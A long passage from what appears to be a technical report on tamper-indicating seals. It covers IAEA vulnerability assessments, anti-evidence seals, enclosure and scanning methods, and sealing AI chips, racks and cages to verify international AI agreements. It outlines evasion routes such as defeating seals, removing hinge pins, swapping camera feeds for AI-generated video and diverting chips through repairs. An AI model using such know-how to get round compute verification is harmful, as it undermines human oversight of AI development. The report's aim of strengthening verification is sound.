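| Inspectors or users missed it in rigorous blind or double-blind tests | 7% | 28 |
| Inspectors or users missed it in informal tests | 7% | 28 |
| Inspectors or users saw a demonstration and agreed that it would work | 22% | 86 |
| Users heard a briefing and agreed that it would work | 30% | 118 |
| The team had no user to ask and relied on its own experience | 34% | 134 |

In a blind test, the inspectors do not know which seals were attacked, and in a double-blind test, the people running it do not know either. Only about one attack in seven went through any test in which users or inspectors looked for signs of tampering and missed them. Users agreeing after a briefing that an attack would work is weaker evidence, but it has some value because they have little reason to admit that their own seals are vulnerable. For a third of the attacks, only the attackers judged the result.

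According to Johnston and Garcia in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, thorough blind tests were rare mainly because sponsors were rarely willing to pay for them. They also noted that managers often sent their best inspectors to the trials, and that these inspectors were on high alert. Routine inspections would therefore probably catch fewer attacks than the trials did.

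People can be very poor at spotting tampering with unfamiliar products. At a conference on seals in 2006, a student on Johnston's team tampered with nine of 30 food and drug products, and 71 specialists in tamper detection each had to pick three suspect products out of ten. The specialists did no better than guessing, which would get about one of the three right. The experiment used shop packaging, whereas an IAEA inspector has a reference image of the individual seal. But it suggests that general expertise does not make up for not knowing what a particular seal should look like.

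Stricter checks also produce more false alarms. In another of the team's experiments, volunteers compared impressions of ancient-style clay seals with forgeries and were wrong nearly a third of the time. They called too many genuine impressions fake, although they knew forgeries were a small minority. If examiners in Vienna wrongly rejected 1% of 17,000 sound seals a year (an assumed rate), inspectors would have to go back and measure about 170 containers unnecessarily.

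Johnston and Garcia graded attacks on four levels, according to the strictest inspection that would miss them. An attack at the lowest level goes undetected when the inspector follows the usual procedure. One at the second level goes undetected even if the inspector looks unusually carefully at the outside of the seal, and one at the third even if the inspector opens the seal and examines the inside. At the highest level, even state-of-the-art forensic analysis does not detect the attack.

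The team placed about 15% of its 289 attacks at the highest level because it could not think of any technique that would reveal them. That is about 43 attacks on 198 designs, so at most 22% of the designs failed at that level. A sufficiently thorough examination could have caught every attack the team demonstrated on the other designs. The 22% figure could understate the danger, since the team looked for simple attacks first and usually had no need for more sophisticated ones.

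The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson described a similar difference between inspections in his textbook chapter *Security Printing and Seals*. Forgeries usually get past untrained members of the public and usually fail in the manufacturer's laboratory, if the product and the inspection are well designed. The outcome is least certain when a trained inspector checks an item in the field with portable equipment. Anderson was writing mainly about banknotes and documents, but he also considered most seals fairly easy to defeat.

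By this reasoning, the metal cap seal gets the strongest kind of check, while the FVPS gets a weaker one that gives an answer on the spot. The IAEA could partly make up for this weakness by bringing a random sample of FVPS seals back to a laboratory. If it examined one in ten and always recognised a defeated seal, it would have an 88% chance of catching an operator who had defeated 20 seals, but only a 10% chance of catching an operator who had defeated one.

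### How far the results apply to the IAEA

Of the 244 designs, 46 (19%) were in use somewhere in the world for nuclear safeguards. These included seals that states used to protect their own material from theft, including some wax seals in Russia. The IAEA uses far fewer types. Johnston's articles do not name the 46 or give separate results for them, so readers cannot tell how quickly the team defeated any particular IAEA seal. He wrote that no seal, including those in nuclear use, had required a sophisticated attack.

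The IAEA faces a stronger opponent than most owners of seals. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, pointed out that a country guarding its own material mainly worries about individuals or small groups, while the IAEA must contend with a whole state's money, laboratories and intelligence services. They estimated that a state has a million to a billion times the resources of an individual or small group.

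Johnston and Maerli also criticised the IAEA for adopting the metal cap seal and the T-1 radio seal, which were designed for the easier task of domestic use in the United States. They considered the changes made for the IAEA very minor. Adopting these designs could help an attacker practise. The team needed dozens or even hundreds of samples for a good assessment, and a state might find it easier to collect samples of a widely used American design than of one made only for the IAEA. The state would still have to reproduce the marks inside the individual seal.

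Short attack times matter less to the IAEA than to a haulage company. A thief may have only a few minutes alone with a lorry, but a facility operator may have months between inspections, so a two-hour attack is almost as useful to the operator as one that takes 43 seconds. The agency is mainly concerned with whether an attacked seal passes its check. The best guide to this is the grading of attacks by the inspection they survive, but Johnston and Garcia did not break down those results by type of seal.

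Attack times matter where a camera watches the container. If the camera takes a picture every five minutes, a 43-second attack that starts at a random moment has an 86% chance of falling entirely between two pictures, while a two-hour attack would appear in about 24. Removing the contents also takes time, so the camera may still photograph the theft even if it misses the attack on the seal. Los Alamos National Laboratory made the general point in 1997 that a defeated seal does not mean the whole security programme has failed.

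### The IAEA's own assessments

The IAEA's seals may well be better than the average of the 244 in Johnston's study. The IAEA requires a positive vulnerability assessment before it authorises a seal, so a design that fails may never reach the field. Most of the commercial seals in the study probably never had to meet such a requirement. Brockman, Johnston and colleagues (2010), in *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*, described the authorisation process as rigorous and listed a positive assessment as only one of its many requirements.

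Outsiders have little evidence for judging how much better these seals are. The accounts of the ultrasonic cask bolt and EOSS by Littmann, Haddal and their colleagues give at most the assessors' conclusion, without stating how many attacks the assessors tried, how long they had or whether real inspectors examined the attacked seals. The agency has good reason to keep the attacks themselves secret, because an operator could use them.

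Some of this information could be public without helping an attacker. Johnston and Garcia recommended that assessors issue an unclassified summary without sensitive details, so that others could judge how thorough the assessment had been. They wanted assessors to report, among other things, their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and the number, time and cost of the attacks.

Johnston also objected to treating an assessment as something to pass, and compared it to an IQ test, which nobody passes or fails. If a project needs a positive result to survive, its sponsors have a reason to prefer assessors who find few weaknesses. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, a paper by the Argonne team, warned that seals in future treaties were particularly likely to become "security theatre", measures that look protective but provide little security. An agency still needs a threshold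 for deciding whether to use a seal, but it can reduce the pressure for a positive result by having the assessors report to someone other than the designers.

The published test results are also old. Johnston and Warner repeated the figures for the same 244 designs in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, slides from their time at Argonne. The team collected those figures before the FVPS or the successor to EOSS existed. The underlying problem remained in 2024, when DSIAC, a US defence information centre, carried an announcement from Sandia that the IAEA was concerned that someone could counterfeit its devices, or bypass and repair them.

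### Training, and assessors on the design team

According to Johnston, 60% of the 393 attacks had simple and cheap remedies, and another 27% had feasible but more difficult or expensive ones. That leaves 13%, about 50 attacks, without a practical remedy. Some remedies involved small changes to the seal, but more often users had to change how they installed and inspected it.

Johnston wanted inspectors to know the likely attacks on their particular seal, handle samples of attacked seals and practise spotting the signs. He also wanted them to have an untouched seal for comparison, which most lacked. The IAEA's reference images partly meet this need, but they are mainly used to check a seal's identity. An examiner looking for a repaired seal would learn more from seals that a skilled attacker had opened and closed.

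The agency could also test its examiners by mixing, say, 100 defeated metal cap seals into the thousands that return to Vienna each year. At the earlier estimate of 12 minutes per seal, this would add only 20 hours of work. If the examiners found all 100, the agency could conclude with 95% confidence that they would catch at least 97% of seals defeated by the same methods. The result would not apply to methods the testers had not thought of.

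Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco reported that users almost never adopted even simple improvements. Johnston and Garcia described managers who were alarmed by a demonstration, relaxed when they heard there was an easy fix, and then never applied it. They also recommended a second assessment after any change, because a fix can create a new weakness, but such assessments were rare.

According to Brockman and colleagues, the General Physics Institute in Moscow suggested in 1998 that vulnerability assessors should work with a seal's designers from the earliest possible stage. The assessors can then point out weaknesses while the seal is still a drawing and cheaper to change, instead of rejecting a finished seal after years of investment. Involving them early adds cost and delays the seal, but it makes an expensive failure at the end less likely.

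The IAEA used this approach for the VOID-3, an improved adhesive label seal that should tear or visibly deform when someone peels it off. Adhesive seals were a sensible choice for trying the method because the 28 adhesive tapes were the largest group in the 94-seal study, and all of them had failed. Kravtchenko and Wishard, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on the IAEA's replacement for the metal cap seal. Independent assessors are still useful at the end, because people who helped design a seal may become attached to it and overlook its faults.

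### Seals that erase a secret

Johnston believed the basic flaw of conventional seals is that they have to preserve the evidence of an opening until the next inspection, which gives an intruder time to hide or erase it, or to fit a fresh copy of the seal. His team proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold secret information from the start and destroy it when they detect an opening. The inspector checks for the secret instead of for damage, so an intruder has nothing to repair, and a copy of the hardware is useless without the secret.

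*New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, by Johnston, Warner and colleagues, describes five electronic prototypes. One, the Time Trap, is a battery-powered device that sits inside the container. Its light sensor detects when someone opens the container. When an inspector switches the device on, it picks one of 65,535 possible keys at random. It then calculates a new two-letter code every minute from that key and the time, but keeps its display blank.

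When the container is opened, the device shows the time and the code for that minute, and erases the key within microseconds. The inspector reports the time and code to headquarters, which also has the key and can check that they match. If an intruder opened the container earlier, the display will show the wrong time. The intruder could reprogram the seal or substitute another, but would need the right code for the minute when the inspector opens the container. An inspector who never opened the container would not know the right code either. The code is two letters, each from a set of 13, so there are 169 possible codes and a guess has about a 0.6% chance of being right.

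The parts cost less than $8. Another of the team's prototypes was a seal for lorries that an inspector checks by radio from outside. The inspector's handheld unit speaks one of 135 slogans, and a wrong slogan means someone has opened the lorry. This seal would suit the IAEA better than the Time Trap, since the agency uses seals partly to avoid opening containers.

Some of the agency's electronic seals already work on a similar principle. EOSS erases its keys when someone breaches its housing, although opening its loop only adds a log entry. RMSA's regular signed reports resemble what the team called "Town Crier" monitoring, in which a device keeps sending an "all OK" signal that only the inspectorate can predict.

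Johnston and Warner listed several problems with anti-evidence seals. The batteries run down, someone has to keep the secrets safe, and an intruder may find a way past the sensors. The false alarm rate was also uncertain. Johnston and colleagues had rated the security of their five prototypes from medium to high, but called these estimates speculation because none of the designs was fully developed. They had also invented the prototypes, so a separate team would need to attack them before anyone relied on the ratings.

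Battery failure would be a particular problem in nuclear stores. The seal cannot reliably distinguish a flat battery from tampering, so it has to erase its secret in both cases. If anti-evidence seals failed as often as the radio seals at K-Area, inspectors would have to treat many unopened containers as opened and measure their contents again.

The design may be most useful where the operator's staff handle the seals. Johnston and colleagues noted in 2005 that staff could leave a conventional seal not fully closed, or palm it and attach another, while inspectors watched. The next check would expose a substitute because it would not contain the secret. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the staff had closed the container before the seal was set.

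## When the container is the weak point

In January 2003 IAEA inspectors inventoried the explosives in a group of bunkers at Al Qaqaa, a military site about 30 miles south of Baghdad, and put new seals on the doors. The bunkers held HMX, a high explosive that can serve as an igniter in a nuclear weapon. According to the Associated Press in *UN says it warned US about explosives stockpile* (2004), inspectors returned in March, found the seals unbroken and left without looking at the explosives.

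The bunkers also had ventilation openings. Fox News obtained a copy of the agency's inspection report and wrote in *U.S. Team Took 250 Tons of Iraqi Munitions* (2004) that inspectors had noted the openings gave easy access to the explosives even though the doors were locked. ABC News, which had also seen inspection documents, reported that someone could have removed the slats and made the seals useless.

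The agency did not dispute that the openings existed. Its spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, told the Associated Press that inspectors had checked the slats for tampering and judged the confinement sufficient as long as they kept checking the site. Jacques Baute, its chief inspector for Iraq, told the *Los Angeles Times* (*Army Removed Tons of Explosives*) that inspectors would notice if somebody had taken the vents apart, even if they had put them back with fresh concrete. But a spokesman conceded to Fox News that in March inspectors had checked only the locked doors. The unbroken seals showed that nobody had used the doors since January, but not whether anyone had opened the vents.

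Nobody has shown that any explosives left through the vents, and the evidence suggests they did not. In *Letter dated 25 October 2004 from the Secretary-General*, Annan (2004) relayed Iraq's report to the Security Council that looters had taken 195 tons of sealed HMX after Baghdad fell on 9 April 2003. A television crew filmed barrels inside the site on 18 April, and experts who studied the footage told ABC News that the barrels contained HMX (*Video Suggests Explosives Disappeared After U.S. Took Control*, 2004). The footage also appears to show American soldiers cutting the IAEA's wire seals.

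Ordinary containers have similar weaknesses. An intruder can cut through a wall, or drive out a door's hinge pins and open it from the hinge side without touching the seal on the hasp. The IAEA's 2011 handbook therefore requires a full check to cover the container's entire surface, including its welds.

### Device bodies, item enclosures and rooms

A tamper-indicating enclosure is a container that shows signs if someone breaches its walls, not just its lid. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) sorts these enclosures by size. The smallest are the bodies of devices such as seals and cameras. Next are item enclosures, such as drums of nuclear material and equipment cabinets, and the largest are whole rooms.

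The choice of method also depends on who owns the container. Inspectors can choose the material of their own cabinets, but an operator's drums usually follow a standard design, and the operator may not allow anyone to coat or alter them. Methods that only examine the existing wall are then the most practical.

| Method | How a breach shows | What it suits | Power between visits | Operator's own container | Use by the IAEA |
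|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder paint | Repaired paint looks different | Equipment cabinets | No | Only if the operator allows repainting | Routine |
| Anodised aluminium | Damage exposes bare metal | Device bodies | No | No | Routine |
| Optical fibre in walls | Light no longer gets through | Device bodies, containers | Yes, if monitored continuously | Only as an added wrap | Routine in cameras |
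| Conductive fabric | Electrical resistance changes | Large containers | Yes | Yes, as a cover | Concept only in 2015 |
| Patterned shrink wrap | Printed pattern no longer matches its photograph | Items small enough to wrap | No | Yes, if the operator agrees | None reported |
| Eddy current scan | Metal responds differently at a cut, plug or weld | Metal containers | No | Yes | Laboratory prototype; field use unclear |
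| Flash thermography | Repaired spot heats or cools differently | Equipment, walls | No | Yes | None reported |
| Laser mapping | Surface or weld has changed shape | Casks, flasks, cylinders | No | Yes | In use by 2011 |

### Surfaces that show damage

Manufacturers anodise aluminium by growing a layer of oxide on it, which has a different texture from the metal beneath. Drilling or sawing through this layer exposes the bare aluminium. The IAEA's camera housings and the body of the RMSA radio seal are anodised. The IAEA's equipment cabinets have a powder coating, which is normally sprayed on dry and baked into a continuous skin. Someone who patches a hole in a cabinet must also blend new paint into the old.

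These surfaces need no battery and cost little, but an inspector has to search all of them. Carefully checking a seal body takes seconds, whereas a cabinet 2 m high, 1 m wide and 1 m deep has 10 square metres of surface, including a back and an underside that may be out of reach. Routine work in a nuclear plant also scratches containers, as Smartt and Gastelum warn, so the inspector has to tell an accidental scratch from one that hides a repair.

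A plain anodised or painted box also has nothing to identify it as the original. An operator with a workshop could make a second cabinet, or strip and recoat the damaged one.

Shrink wrap can both identify an item and reveal damage. Inspectors wrap the item in several continuous layers of film, each printed with a different ink pattern, and heat the film until it tightens. They photograph the wrap and compare it with the photographs at the next visit. To hide a cut, someone would have to repair every layer, or rewrap the item and reproduce the overlapping patterns. The wrap suits items that nobody needs to open between visits, but it would not suit equipment cooled by air flowing through its walls.

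Sandia has also tried to make a wall that makes damage obvious, using the chemistry it later put into the Puck seal. Smartt, Corbin and Livesay (2020), in *Visually Obvious Tamper-Indicating Enclosure based on O2-Sensitivity*, set bubbles of the air-sensitive solution in silicone between layers of clear epoxy. When they drilled through the epoxy, the bubbles changed from faint yellow to dark brown over about a day. A single small hole can eventually discolour a whole panel, so the inspector does not have to find the hole.

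That version works only for enclosures built for inspectors. For an operator's existing containers and walls, the team was developing microscopic capsules that could be sprayed or painted on. In an earlier attempt, the team had trouble forming capsules that contained metal compounds.

The enclosure won a research award in November 2025 (Rock-Torcivia, 2025, *R&D 100 Winners protecting nuclear materials*). Smartt called it much better than current systems. But the Puck seals made with the same chemistry darkened in storage, and a false alarm from a whole cabinet would cause inspectors more trouble than one from a seal.

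### Walls that monitor themselves

The IAEA's newer surveillance cameras have a mesh of optical fibre inside their housings, and cutting the mesh stops light from passing through. The foil in the EOSS housing works similarly, but with electricity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed covering whole containers in conductive fabric, with small devices at intervals that measure its resistance. A cut reroutes the current and changes the resistance. Smartt and Gastelum show this "Whole Container Seal" only as a conceptual design.

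A mesh detects a hole only if the drill hits a fibre. If the fibres run 5 mm apart (an assumed spacing), a 2 mm drill can pass between them. A fuel assembly can't fit through a 2 mm hole, but powder might, and a thin probe could reach the electronics of a camera. The spacing therefore has to depend on the contents, and a tighter mesh over a large container needs much more fibre.

Self-monitoring walls cover sides that an inspector cannot see. Like electronic seals, they can report a breach at once but need power and an authenticated log. Power is hard to supply under water or where inspectors visit rarely.

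Fibre can also work without a battery. *A Passive Tamper Indicating Enclosure* (2012) describes research on enclosures with embedded fibre by AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, and the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They wanted to protect warheads awaiting verified dismantlement and the equipment that monitors them. An inspector can check an unpowered fibre with a light at each visit, as with a COBRA seal.

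Another approach is to monitor the space inside the container. A light sensor in a dark box responds when somebody opens the box, and a pressure sensor responds if air leaks in or out. An intruder working in a darkened tent might not trigger the light sensor, and the pressure sensor is no use in a container with a vent.

### Scanning metal for hidden repairs

The best published measurements of how well inspectors could find a repaired wall come from Sandia's work on eddy currents. Tolk and Stoker's *Eddy-Current Testing of Welded Stainless Steel Storage Containers* describes a check they were designing for welded steel cans of nuclear material. A proposed store at the Savannah River Site was to hold 5,000 of these cans in a vault without utilities, so cameras could not monitor them and inspectors would have to rely on the cans themselves for evidence.

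The steel is normally non-magnetic, but drilling, cutting and welding change both its magnetism and its conductivity. An eddy current probe, the kind of instrument the IAEA planned to use on seal wires, detects these changes. Tolk and Stoker drilled two holes 1 mm wide and two holes 2 mm wide in a steel plate 1 cm thick. They closed the holes with precisely machined plugs cut from the same piece of steel, and plated one plug of each size with gold to improve the electrical contact with the plate. Then they ground the surface until the plate looked unblemished and the plugs were extremely hard to feel.

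The scan showed all four plugs. The gold noticeably weakened the signal but did not hide it, so even an intruder who knew how the scanner worked and prepared for it would have failed in this test.

Four successes are a small sample, however. A scanner that missed half of all such plugs would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The engineers were also looking for plugs they had made themselves, in a small flat plate, and they did not report a false alarm rate.

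The depth of the scan depends on its frequency. The currents fall to about 37% of their surface strength at a depth of

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ)),

where ρ is the metal's resistivity, f the frequency and μ its magnetic permeability. For this steel at the 2 million cycles per second that Tolk and Stoker used, δ is about 0.3 mm. The probe therefore examined only a thin outer layer of the plate, which was enough because the edge of a plug that runs through the wall reaches the surface. Reducing the frequency a hundredfold would take the currents ten times deeper.

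Scanning also takes time. Tolk and Stoker took a reading every 0.63 mm, so their 144-by-65-point image covered about 9 by 4 cm. A 200-litre drum has a surface of about 2 square metres and would need about 5 million readings at that spacing, which would take nearly an hour and a half at an assumed 1,000 readings a second. Inspectors could scan more coarsely, but might then miss a 1 mm plug.

Each weld also has its own magnetic pattern. Two scans of the same can's bottom weld nearly matched, while a second can gave a very different curve. An inspector could therefore compare a weld with its earlier scan to check that the can is the same one and that nobody has cut it open and rewelded it. Tolk and Stoker had not yet tested whether the readings stayed stable over the years or whether someone could fool the scanner. The scanning equipment would stay at the operator's site, so they planned to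 house it in its own sealed, tamper-indicating enclosure.

Eddy current testing works only on materials that conduct electricity, and the operator may not let inspectors bring the instrument in. The Sandia system was a laboratory prototype. In 2020 Smartt, Corbin and Livesay listed eddy current among the checks then in use, but named no site that used it on container walls.

### Laser maps of surfaces and welds

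A laser can record the shape of a container's surface without touching it. The IAEA's handbook describes a system, developed by the Joint Research Centre at Ispra, that maps the cracks, pits, corrosion and dents on part of a container and compares them with a reference image. Unlike many of the alternatives, it was in use by 2011.

*Containment Verification Using 3D Laser Technology* (2007) explains the method for the flasks that carry MOX fuel. Inspectors first map the whole flask, with the welds in finer detail than the rest. At later visits they scan random parts. The software measures how the width, height and cross-section of the weld vary along its length, and looks for the same sequence in the reference map. It can find a match wherever along the weld the scan starts, so inspectors don't have to align the instrument precisely.

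The work concluded that the method detects tampering reliably, but random scanning catches some attacks more easily than others. Anyone who cuts the weld to remove a lid has to remake the whole weld, so a scan of any stretch would show the change. A small patch in the side is easier to miss. If inspectors scan a random tenth of the surface at each visit, they have about a 10% chance of scanning a given patch in one visit and about a 65% chance in ten. Continuing corrosion could also make an untouched container differ from its reference.

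Refalo, an engineer at Savannah River, proposed that the IAEA map the closure welds on containers of surplus American nuclear material with a laser displacement sensor, which measures the distance to a surface. The earlier plan was to X-ray the welds, but that cost too much and needed two systems that would themselves have to reveal tampering. A laser is simpler but measures only the surface, while eddy currents respond to the metal just beneath it.

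A second laser system from Ispra identifies cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, by the fine structure of their surfaces. Inspectors record the cylinders due for use in the coming months with a portable unit, and a fixed unit then recognises each one as it moves through the plant. A match on one area of the surface shows that a cylinder is the one inspectors recorded, but not that the rest of its wall is intact.

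### Checking a whole room

For rooms, the IAEA has instruments it first adopted to check whether a plant matches the operator's declared design. In *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, Jung, Lebrun and colleagues describe a laser scanner that builds a three-dimensional model of a room in a few minutes, accurate to millimetres. Software compares it with an earlier model and colours anything that has moved more than a distance the inspector sets. The scanner need not stand in the same place each time. Since 2014 inspectors have used such scans to record new tunnels at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent fuel.

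A scan like this could show a new doorway, a missing panel or a ventilation grille put back a centimetre out of line. It would miss a flush repair like those in Tolk and Stoker's plate, where the plugs sat within 15 micrometres of the surface even before grinding. It also cannot measure a wall behind a stack of drums, so inspectors have to scan from several positions or have the drums moved. When Jung and colleagues wrote, the agency had used the scanner at a Japanese facility but was still testing it for checks on containment.

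Other instruments detect features beneath the surface. Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into a floor or wall and picks up echoes from cavities, pipes and steel bars. Its range is up to 15 m in dry concrete but sometimes less than 1 m in wet clay. The agency's infrared cameras distinguish temperatures 0.1 °C apart and can show pipes or slabs hidden in a wall if they are warmer or cooler than their surroundings.

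Flash thermography works without such a difference because the inspector briefly heats the surface and watches how the heat spreads. A plug or a gap behind the surface changes the pattern. Smartt and Gastelum list it as a way to check both rooms and operators' containers, but they give no detection rates or examples of the IAEA using it.

If inspectors only need to know whether anyone has entered the room, they can install microwave or infrared sensors that detect movement or body heat. These require no changes to the walls and cover corners outside a scanner's view. Once the intruder leaves, the room looks as it did before, so the only evidence is the sensor's log, which inspectors must be able to authenticate.

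## Sealing stored chips, cages and server racks

A data centre has the same weak points as a bunker or a drum store, but chips, unlike uranium used in a bomb, can be put back after misuse. An operator could take AI chips out of a crate, train a forbidden model on them for two months and return them, and an inspector who counted them afterwards would find none missing. Unbroken evidence of who had access between visits therefore matters more for chips than for uranium.

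### What the proposals ask of seals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance, from satellite images to data centre inspections. It calls the IAEA's seals the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. The comparison works best for stored chips, because the IAEA's most common seals suit containers that operators rarely open.

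*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, also cites the agency's seals as a precedent. The draft would require states to move AI chips into declared facilities if they are in a cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Its list of ways to monitor the chips includes inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements, but not seals. If the available methods do not give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or some other approved means must continually verify that they stay off. Seals would suit this task because staff have little reason to open a server rack that must stay off.

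Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, grouped seals on chips with tamper-evident packaging and video surveillance, and judged that these measures could be ready in one to five years. They noted that the measures help detect violators but do not prevent tampering, so an agreement also needs enforcement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposed a narrower use of tamper evidence. Sensors and data loggers attached to AI clusters would sit inside enclosures that show tampering, and inspectors would routinely examine a random sample of the enclosures.

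Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for verifying AI agreements should meet the IAEA's standard, so that an attack leaves evidence inspectors can find later, but does not have to be tamper-proof against a state. A state's laboratories can edit or probe individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands.

That reasoning does not apply to seals. In the Los Alamos tests, repeating a known attack on another seal of the same design cost a median of nine cents. A state that had learned to defeat one rack seal could probably defeat hundreds, unless inspectors or cameras caught it.

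Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats seals as one helpful layer. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that unguarded hardware will show signs of tampering by a highly capable adversary. In the proposed system, inspectors continuously monitor who enters and leaves the data centre, which devices those people touch, the perimeter, and the cabling of the inspectors' own equipment. They check the seals only occasionally, in random samples.

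### Matching seals to objects

The choice of seal depends mainly on how often staff have a legitimate reason to open the object.

| Object | Suitable seal | What to secure besides the door or lid |
|---|---|---|
| Crate of stored chips | Single-use seal, preferably one that inspectors can check in place | Base, side boards, hinges |
| Cage around a group of racks | Fibre loop with an event log | Panel bolts, roof, space under a raised floor, cable trays |
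| Rack in use | Fibre loop with an event log | Rear door, side panels, top and base, cable entries, cooling openings |
| Rack that must stay off | Single-use seal or fibre loop | The same parts, plus the power connection |

### Crates of stored chips

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for ways to check where exported AI chips end up. One method times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse because they are not yet installed and connected to a network, but seals could cover that period.

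An intact seal indicates that a crate's contents haven't changed since the inspector closed it, but those contents could have been fake from the start. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during an inspection.

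Before sealing a crate, inspectors should therefore test some of the contents. Avellar and Grunewald recommend probing the equipment to check that it works. As a stronger check, they suggest switching on a chip and having it prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic key. Testing every chip this way would take much longer than reading labels, so inspectors could test a random sample and seal the rest if the sample passes.

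Someone can get into a wooden crate by unscrewing a board from its base, without touching a seal on the lid. Stored chips need no power or cooling, so inspectors can enclose them on every side. They could use a steel container, or cover the whole crate, including its underside, in patterned shrink wrap.

The time between checks matters as much as the strength of the crate. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. By the treaty's estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach that number, or roughly 11,700 days for a single chip. An operator who took H100s out of storage would reach the limit in 12 days with 1,000 chips or 90 days with 130.

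If inspectors visit every three months and use single-use seals, they would discover an opened seal at their next visit. By then, an operator with more than about 130 H100s in the store could have finished the forbidden run. Larger stores would also need a camera or an electronic seal that reports an opening immediately. The limit would be lower for faster chips.

Sealing every crate separately also takes a lot of work. A store of 10,000 chips, with eight chips to a server and one server to a crate, would need 1,250 seals. Checking each seal four times a year would mean 5,000 checks, equal to about a fifth of the seals the IAEA verified in 2025. Sealing steel shipping containers that hold ten crates each would instead require 500 checks a year, but anyone who opened one container would have access to 80 chips.

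When chips leave the store, the draft treaty would require 14 days' notice, approval from the treaty's technical body and an opportunity for inspectors to observe. An inspector could then seal the crate at departure, and another inspector could check it on arrival.

### Cages and racks in use

Data centres often put a wire cage around a group of racks to separate one customer's equipment from another's. A seal on the cage door is little use if someone can unbolt a mesh panel from outside, climb over the top or lift a floor tile. Inspectors can put the bolts on the inside, extend the mesh to the ceiling and block the space under the floor, but the cage still needs openings for cables and cooling.

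A rack has similar but smaller openings. Air-cooled racks usually have perforated doors, liquid-cooled racks need holes for hoses, and both need holes for network and power cables. One fibre loop can pass through the handles of the front and rear doors and through brackets on the side panels, so that opening a door or removing a side panel interrupts the light. Metal plates fastened from inside the rack around the cables and hoses would stop anyone from enlarging those holes without first opening a door.

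The maximum size of the openings depends on what the agreement restricts. If it only requires chips to stay where they are, the gaps need to be too small for a chip and its circuit board to pass through. A restriction on how chips are connected is much harder to enforce, because an optical fibre fits through a hole a few millimetres wide.

Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to allow fast connections within small groups of, say, 128 chips, with only slow ones between groups. Operators could still use the chips to answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model across groups. Inspectors would have to seal the doors and also covers over the network sockets, and staff would have to break a seal to replace a faulty cable.

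Cameras can show what staff did while a rack was open, if the footage is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could replace the live video with an AI-generated feed. They suggest combining cameras with laser scanners that monitor a boundary around the equipment, because the operator would then have to defeat several independent systems at once.

An operator could also use repairs to remove chips, by reporting a working chip as broken, fitting a replacement and using the original elsewhere. The draft treaty therefore counts broken and surplus chips as working until its technical body has certified their destruction. At the lowest of the failure rates below, a site of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, enough to fill six racks of 72.

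Failed chips and spares need sealed storage too. Staff could drop failed chips through a slot into a sealed box without waiting for an inspector. Spares have to come out again, so a fibre-loop seal that logs each opening would suit their storage better. At each visit, the inspector could check that the chips in the racks, the spares and the failed chips still add up to the declared total.

### A site with 100,000 chips

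A site with 100,000 chips, at 72 per rack, has 1,389 racks. With one EOSS seal per rack and 32 seals per chain, it needs 44 chains. An inspector could read all the seals from 44 points, or from a single room if the chains ended there.

At the $3,000 per electronic seal assumed earlier, the seals would cost about $4.2 million. The chips would cost $3 billion at the price of $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use. The seals would add about 0.14% to that cost, well within Cankaya's target of keeping verification equipment below 10%, and ideally 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Cables, readers and inspectors' salaries would be extra.

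If the batteries last two years, staff would change them in about 695 seals a year, or 13 a week. Running the seals on mains power from the racks, with the batteries as a backup, could remove most of this work.

The number of openings for repair is harder to estimate because published failure rates measure different things. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year.

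According to Alibaba figures given in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), 0.057% of the links between servers and their rack's switch fail each month, and 0.051% of the switches crash or have a critical error. Assuming one link per chip and one switch per rack, network faults would add about 690 repairs a year.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher figure from IBM, which found that 2–5% of hardware failed each month and that many failures needed repair by the supplier. The table applies this rate to eight-chip servers, which is also an assumption.

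| Basis of the estimate | Openings a year | Openings a day | Openings per rack a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip replacements only | 450 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Chip replacements and network faults | 1,140 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 2% of servers a month | 3,000 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| 5% of servers a month | 7,500 | 20.5 | 5.4 |

Estimates of how often training stops are higher still, but they don't reliably indicate how many repairs are needed. *MCCL* (2026) and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) both repeat an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every half hour, or 17,500 a year. *MCCL* derives it by assuming that each network link fails once every five years on average. Alibaba's rate implies one failure per link about every 146 years.

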